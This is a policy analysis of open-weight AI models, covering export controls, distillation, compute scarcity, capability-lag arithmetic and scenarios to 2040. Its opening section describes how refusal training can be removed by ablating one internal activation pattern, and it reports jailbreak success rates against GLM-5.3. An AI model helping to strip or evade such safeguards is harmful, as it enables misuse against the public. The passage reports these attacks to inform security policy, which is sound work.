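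### What attackers gain

Developers train open models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo the training. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed a simple way to do this. They compared a model's internal activity when it reads harmful and harmless requests, and found that refusal depended largely on one pattern. When they removed the pattern, the model mostly stopped refusing and otherwise worked much as before. The method succeeded on all 13 models they tried.

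Attackers may not need to alter the weights. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The House committees estimated that removing the safeguards altogether would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, which gave defenders a short head start.

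Epoch AI's researchers found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could work backwards from fixes to the Firefox browser to build attacks on the flaws they corrected. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only a single click from the victim. Firefox's makers publish the corrected code before most users receive the update, so even users who install every update promptly are exposed for the days in between.

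Criminals have already used open models in serious attacks. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. Public reports cited by the House committees say the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. On 24 November, Britain's NCSC reported a "marked rise" in attacks and said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Because some attackers used resold access, withdrawing every open model would not have prevented the whole increase. The NCSC did not publish how much of the increase involved open models and how much involved resold access.

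### How Washington can narrow the supply

Members of Congress have proposed restricting Chinese models in the United States. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China. The House committees' November report is more cautious and recommends building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are running and punishing illicit extraction. A ban on American use would take customers from Chinese developers, but it would not affect copies in Warsaw or Jakarta.

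Action against distillation would have a broader effect, because it affects the models that Chinese developers can build next. American firms can close suspicious accounts, check customers' identities and hide their models' reasoning. These measures would also burden honest foreign customers, who would have to tell an American company more about themselves and would see less of how its model reached a conclusion.

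Chips are probably the tightest constraint. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia's best processors without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). People familiar with Moonshot's thinking told The Business Times that the company expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

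Some arithmetic shows what that would do to the lag. Suppose an open model is *L* months behind when it comes out, and the developer releases a new one every *T* months. The lag grows by a month each month until the next release, so on average it is

*L* + *T*/2.

If *L*, the lag at release, is four months, the average lag is seven months with a release every six months and ten months with a release every twelve. Just before each new release, the lag reaches 10 months on the six-month schedule and 16 months on the twelve-month schedule. Other developers' releases would fill some of the gap, but the rule applies to every Chinese company. The estimate also relies on unnamed sources and assumes a complete loss of access, which the licensing system may not cause.

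A state that adopts Kimi as insurance against Washington still depends partly on Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly conclude that open models are more capable and more politically exposed than people usually assume.

### Why Chinese developers might publish less

China's draft export controls would give Beijing a say over the release of the largest models. Developers also have commercial reasons to publish less. CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion. Shareholders who pay that much expect profits, which are hard to make when 28 other hosts can sell the same product.

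Some Chinese developers have begun to restrict access to their models. Edwards and Emberson list several of Alibaba's stronger models, including Qwen3-Max, as available only over a network. The House committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer. The committees see this as the second stage of a plan to make other countries dependent and then charge them, and they quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The quotation shows that some people in China think this way, but it is weaker evidence of the companies' motives, since they may simply need the money.

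If Chinese firms stopped publishing their best models, users could turn to American and European open-weight models. But in late November 2026, the strongest of those scored well below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to contain software that anyone could copy. For most of the 1990s, its export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally sell mass-market products abroad only with weak 40-bit keys. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP, a free program that encrypted email far more strongly, and copies soon appeared overseas. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

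US export controls covered encryption software but not books, so PGP's supporters printed its source code, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program legally. By 1999 a team at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

American export controls on encryption affected millions of people who never looked for an alternative. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys at home and a 40-bit version abroad, and many foreign users took the weaker one. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the 40-bit version in eight days, using spare time on his colleagues' computers. The weak codes outlived the controls. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could still force many websites, including American government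 ones, to use them.

The history of PGP, an encryption program, suggests that no government can recall a model once people want it and have copies. But PGP was much easier to run and replace than a large AI model.

| | PGP in the 1990s | Kimi K3 in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Fitted on a floppy disk | 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per weight |
| Needed to run it | A home computer | A server costing about half a million dollars |
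| Needed to build a better one | A few good programmers | Thousands of advanced chips and an experienced team |
| Time before it fell behind | Many years | Months |

Foreign programmers could write their own encryption because the mathematics was public and computers were cheap, but only a few companies can train a successor to K3, and Washington and Beijing can both pressure them. American courts may limit Washington's options at home. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and it is unclear whether the same reasoning would cover weights, which no human can read. Chips have no such protection, and customs officers can stop a shipment of servers. A dependent state that has K3's weights but no hardware to run them gains very little.

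## Whether open models could change the balance by the late 2030s

Open models could weaken the hold of frontier firms and their home states by the late 2030s only if they caught up with the frontier, or at least became good enough for most military tasks. A model two years behind might still translate every message an army intercepts. The states that download open models would also need the hardware to run them at scale, since even a model that matched the frontier might do little for a state with a hundred servers.

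Forecasts this far ahead deserve only modest confidence. In 2016, researchers had not yet published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. No public forecast seems to estimate how far open models will lag behind closed ones in 2035 or 2040, and the official foresight studies that look that far ahead describe broad trends. *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, from NATO's Science and Technology Organization, expects unequal access to new technology and a growing problem of dependence on private companies for critical defence needs. *Global Trends 2040*, which the US National Intelligence Council published in 2021, describes five possible worlds, including "Separate Silos", in which countries have split into blocs that try to supply themselves. Either study could turn out right whether open models matter a great deal or hardly at all, so it is more useful to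 ask what would happen if present rates continued, sped up or stopped.

### Why a constant lag can mean a growing gap

Open models can stay the same number of months behind while the difference in what they can do keeps growing. If the capability of the best models doubles every *D* months and open models are *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

If the doubling time *D* is four months, an eight-month lag is two doublings, so the leader is fourfold ahead. If *D* is two months, the same lag is four doublings, and the leader is sixteenfold ahead. For a given lag, halving the doubling time squares the leader's advantage. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If that is right, developers of open models would have to double their own pace just to keep the lag constant, and they would still end up further behind in capability.

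| Lag in months | Leader's advantage if *D* = 5.5 months | If *D* = 4 months | If *D* = 2 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 8 | 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 12 | 4.5-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 24 | 21-fold | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures a model by how long a person would need for the tasks it completes half the time. It finds that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the leading closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of about twelve hours, which implies about seven hours for an open model at the same date. If both kept doubling at that rate, the ratio would stay at 1.74, but the difference of five hours would grow to weeks and then months of work.

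*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on international limits to AI development, adds a third measure, catch-up time, to the lag and the capability gap. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and remain ahead. A leader six months ahead of a follower that works at half its speed could stop for a year. The paper also assumes that a follower closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by learning from the leader's work. On that assumption, a bigger gap gives the follower more to copy, which tends to limit how large the gap grows.

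### The falling price of a fixed capability

Once a model has reached a given capability, the price of using that capability falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

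At a rate of 13-fold a year, the price falls about 5.5-fold in eight months. A state that waits eight months for an open model therefore misses that period of use but pays less than a fifth of the original price. The fall slows as a capability ages, from 75-fold a year when it is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test. Even a 3-fold annual fall, if it lasted, would cut the price of a task about 59,000-fold in ten years.

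The gap formula and the price trend can both hold because they apply to different tasks. The gap between open models and the frontier matters to a ministry that has to beat the newest hacking tool. For work that models could already do last year, such as translating captured documents, a ministry cares about the price.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes instead that open models threaten closed ones less than they appear to, because frontier firms also keep cutting the price of a given level of performance. That is a good commercial argument, but it does little for a government worried about being cut off, since a provider can withdraw a cheap closed model as quickly as an expensive one.

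### Whether open models will catch the frontier

At least one predicted date for parity between open and closed models has already passed. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a related index that day and put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Dborin had not trusted the extrapolation, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

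It would be a mistake to extrapolate from Mozilla's figures, which give a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would close a 1.74-fold gap in about eleven months and then take the lead. But a follower can move faster than the leader simply because it can learn from the leader's work, and that advantage disappears as it catches up. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) does not rule out that open models will overtake closed ones, and finds no visible tendency for closed models to pull away. The record so far is consistent with a lag that fluctuates around a few months.

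The best theoretical case for convergence comes from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader that keeps raising its training budget with a developer whose budget never changes. Better chips and methods help both, and multiply what a fixed budget buys by about 3.9 each year. The leader also spends 3.57 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. But errors in predicting text fall only as a small power of compute, so after *t* years the gap in error is

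*A*(3.9^*t* *C*)^(−*α*) − *A*(14^*t* *C*)^(−*α*),

where *C* is the effective compute both start with, *A* is a constant and *α* is about 0.155. The gap first grows, because the leader is spending more, and then shrinks, because both are running out of errors to remove. It peaks after a little over three years. By the tenth year it is less than half as large as at its peak. A state that could afford a frontier model in 2027 and never raised its budget would on this account be furthest behind around 2030 and much closer in 2037.

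The timing is sensitive to *α*, and an older estimate of it moves the peak to about ten years. The larger doubt is whether models that differ only slightly in how well they predict text also differ only slightly in what they can do. Gundlach and two colleagues returned to that question a year later and reached a less reassuring answer.

### Which military tasks have a ceiling

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether AI developers converge depends on the measure used. The paper calls a measure "meek" if the difference between a developer with fast-growing compute and one with slower-growing compute eventually shrinks to nothing, and "mighty" otherwise. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without a limit is generally meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm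 of compute, which itself hardly grows at all.

In chess, for example, an engine running on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion. A stronger engine therefore adds nothing against a human, but it still beats a weaker engine.

Two models with nearly equal scores on single steps can perform very differently on long tasks. If one model gets 99 per cent of steps right and another gets 99.5 per cent, the first has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake and the second about 139. This matters when any mistake would ruin the whole task.

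Much staff work reaches a point where a better model can't improve it much, such as when a translation is already accurate or a delivery schedule has no wasted trips. Späth (2026) goes further in *The Great AI Game*, an Austrian study produced in cooperation with the country's defence ministry, and considers open models sufficient for most of what states want, including battlefield targeting and autonomous systems. Späth compares the relation between closed and open models to a rubber band that leading firms stretch and distillation pulls back. Späth also warns that this is a recent pattern rather than a law, and that states could be left stranded if distillation stopped working.

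Targeting probably belongs on that list only with a qualification. A model can only get so good at finding a tank in a clear photograph, but an enemy who expects software to be used will turn to decoys and camouflage, and the side with the better model may then be better at detecting them. Fogelson and colleagues call such rewards positional because they go to whoever is ahead, however small the lead, and their theory does not cover rewards of this kind. The rewards in hacking, codebreaking and jamming are largely positional, so a network defence that was good enough in 2036 may fail against an attacker with a model from 2037.

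Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 already capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Mozilla reports two weaknesses in open models that would matter to a military headquarters. On professional work graded by experts, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means graders would prefer its answer about 63 per cent of the time. When models had to find several facts scattered through a very long text, as an intelligence analyst might with thousands of pages of reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41.

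Many such weaknesses should disappear over time. At Gundlach and colleagues' rate of progress, a model that cost $1 billion to train in 2027 would cost about $1,200 to reproduce in 2037. That figure is implausibly low, but even if ten years brought only five years' worth of progress at that rate, the cost would be about $1 million. Any defence ministry that wanted a model of 2027 quality could very probably have one by then.

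### Why free weights leave computing power scarce

If two states have the same open model, the one with far more chips can get far more work from it. A hundred servers capable of running Kimi K3 hold 800 accelerators and cost about $50 million. Colossus 2, a single American site, has roughly 550,000 accelerators. If the chips were equally fast, its owner could run nearly 700 times as many copies of the model and use them to search for software flaws, read intercepted messages and design drones at the same time.

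More chips can also make up for a weaker model by allowing more attempts. Kimi K3 completed the British and American testers' simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed model did so in seven of ten. If those are the true odds and attempts are independent, the closed model needs two attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of success and K3 needs 22. A state with plenty of chips can run the extra twenty. A real defender might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out, so repeated attempts work best for jobs that a state can do in private, such as looking for flaws in a copy of the enemy's software.

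The owners of the most chips are also adding chips fastest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at close to $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would spend about 800 times the price of the state's hundred servers each year. Raw computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, but capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold because newer hardware is better suited to running them. A state that bought its servers only once does not get that improvement.

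China is short of chips too. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and has chosen figures that support them, but Chinese executives also complain about the shortage. If it lasts, China could release excellent model weights and still have less capacity to run them than the United States.

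A smaller state would face practical problems even if it had the chips. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) supports open models for middle powers but warns that countries adopting them would still depend on foreign hardware, cloud services and low-level software. Mozilla's survey of developers found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, mainly because good tools are lacking. Data centres can also be attacked. Chatham House notes that Iran attacked American-owned ones in Gulf Arab countries in early 2026. A country that relied on a single national data centre could lose all its AI in one attack.

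Scarce compute doesn't matter much for tasks that require a limited amount of work. An army has only so many documents to translate, and the cost of translating them keeps falling. Scarcity concentrates power in areas where more output always brings more advantage, above all cyber operations and research on the next model.

### Why training costs cannot keep growing

Suppose that training a frontier model costs $1 billion in late 2027, the low end of the projections, and that the cost then grows 2.4-fold a year, the slower of the two rates that Cottier and colleagues measured. In 2037 it would be

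$1 billion × 2.4^10 ≈ $6.3 trillion.

That is nearly as much as the US federal government spent in 2025. At the faster rate of 3.5-fold a year, the result is $276 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output. Even at the slower rate, a single training run would by 2034 cost more than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested in 2025. The growth has to slow, probably well before then.

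A slowdown would most obviously help developers behind the frontier. A developer that can't match a budget growing 2.4-fold a year may well match one growing 10% a year. Fogelson and colleagues point out that spending depends on revenue, so the gap in compute may shrink if customers stop paying much more for each new model. Dependent states would also benefit, because their servers and adapted models would stay useful for longer.

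The lag measured in months could nevertheless get longer. A follower with 1/*K* of the leader's effective compute is

ln *K* / ln *g*

years behind if the leader's effective compute grows *g*-fold a year. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if Washington tightened its controls. With *g* at 14, as in Gundlach and colleagues' model, a follower with an eleventh of the compute is 11 months behind. If spending stopped growing and only chips and methods improved, *g* would be 3.9 and the same follower would be 21 months behind. Its relative position would not have changed. The leader would just have taken longer to cover the same ground. Chinese developers are closer than either figure today, presumably because they also learn from American models and rent chips abroad.

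The effect of a slowdown also depends on its cause. If investors lose patience, newcomers can hire engineers and buy chips more cheaply. A shortage of electricity or chips would instead protect whoever already has them. The leaders might also respond by keeping better methods secret, which would slow the shared progress that followers rely on. Or they might move chips from training to inference to run more copies of their existing models.

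### Three scenarios to 2040

| | Sustained closed lead | Convergence | Open models withheld or banned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home states | Washington has great leverage over anyone who needs the newest model | They can no longer withhold models, but can still withhold chips | They decide who gets new models, and each tries to keep the other's out |
| Their allies | They trade concessions for access and keep an open model in reserve | They run near-frontier models at home and bargain harder | Their reserve models age, so access agreements matter more each year |
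| Other states | They use models a year or more old, or buy from China | They get the same weights as allies, if they can get hardware | They join a bloc or rely on a smaller developer that still publishes |
| Armed groups | They have older models, which are still dangerous | They have near-frontier models, in small numbers | They keep old copies and look for stolen weights or resold accounts |

The most likely outcome seems to be that open models match closed ones on tasks where extra capability stops helping, but trail them in hacking and other contests against an opponent. A ban on open models could interrupt either trend at short notice, because it needs only a political decision.

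### A sustained closed lead

Closed models would pull further ahead if AI kept speeding up research at the firms with the best unreleased models and governments blocked the ways followers catch up. Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 if it stopped chip smuggling, remote use of American chips and distillation. At Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, models with that lead could do tasks 4.5 to 21 times as long. Anthropic would benefit from all three measures because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. In its second scenario, Washington does little and China is only a few months behind.

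The lead would be harder to erode if firms stopped selling their best models. Francis (2026), who runs a company that sells AI to police forces, proposes that the US government help pay for training and keep the full models for itself and its partners, while the public gets weaker versions. Outsiders couldn't distill the full models because they couldn't query them, and allies couldn't easily tell how far behind they were.

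An early sign would be open models staying more than a year behind closed ones on private tests through several open releases. Other signs would be government contracts that pay for training runs and a widening gap between what firms sell and what they use internally. The scenario's weak point is that controls have to work for a decade. Späth doubts that anyone can reliably prevent distillation at scale, and engineers who know the methods can change employers.

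In this scenario, a place in a trusted-partner scheme is worth most to allies, at least for cyber defence. States outside the schemes would have reason to move closer to Beijing, even if Chinese models were second-best. Armed groups would be behind everyone else, but a small group does not need the newest model to attack a badly defended hospital.

### Convergence

For open models to catch up, frontier spending would have to grow more slowly, and somebody would have to keep paying for models that others get free. Nvidia or Amazon might pay, because either can profit from a free model in a way that Anthropic can't. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Amazon, which released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, rents out computers. A group of middle powers might also pay, to avoid depending on the leaders.

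Early signs of this scenario would include open models staying within about two months of the frontier on private tests through several releases, armies choosing open models in blind trials, and prices for closed models falling to little more than the cost of running them. The scenario would look less likely if the leading firms' training budgets stopped growing around 2030 and open models still did not narrow the gap in capability.

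A home government could no longer cut off an ally's analysts with a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. It could still refuse to sell the next generation of chips, but that would take effect slowly and leave the ally time to negotiate. Chip controls would also hold back rivals less than Washington hopes. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that where a capability has a ceiling, such controls only delay a rival, provided the rival's chips and methods keep improving, however slowly.

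The same reasoning applies to armed groups. Some harms become possible only when a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as reliably reproducing an attack on known software. Once a cheap open model reaches that level, the ability is no longer scarce, even if closed models are better. A group with one consumer graphics card, enough to run an open model about a year behind the frontier, could attack a few targets well. Attacking thousands at once would take far more computing power, which is harder to hide and easier for a state to cut off. Defenders would have the same models and usually more hardware, but they would have to protect all their systems.

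### Open models withheld or banned

Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A formal ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can copy the files. Francis discusses a "soft ban" on foreign open models, in which regulators create enough legal uncertainty that large companies avoid them. Beijing could also end the supply of Chinese open models by refusing permission to publish them, and developers might stop publishing on their own to protect their income.

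If new open models stopped appearing, copies already in use would keep working but would stop improving. If closed capability doubled every 5.5 months, three years without a new open model would multiply closed models' initial lead by about 90. A defence ministry could train its copy further on its own data, which would slow its decline relative to closed models but not stop it.

This scenario is fragile because it needs nearly everyone to hold back. If American and Chinese firms both stopped publishing open models, Mistral or a developer in the Gulf could become the world's main supplier, even with a product well behind the frontier. Chatham House warns that in a more divided market some countries could advertise a lack of safeguards and export offensive tools, much as a few now sell spyware.

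The first signs that open models were becoming harder to get would probably be undramatic. A Chinese developer might keep its flagship model available only over a network for a year, or an export licence for open weights might take months instead of days. American cloud companies might quietly stop hosting foreign models, or a procurement rule might require contractors to certify that they use none. A ministry that saw two or three of these changes would have good reason to download the best weights available and buy the hardware to run them while it still could.

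Such a ban would mainly affect those who obey it. An allied army would give up Chinese model weights if the United States made that a condition of sharing intelligence, and a bank would give them up on its lawyers' advice, but a ransomware gang would keep its copy.
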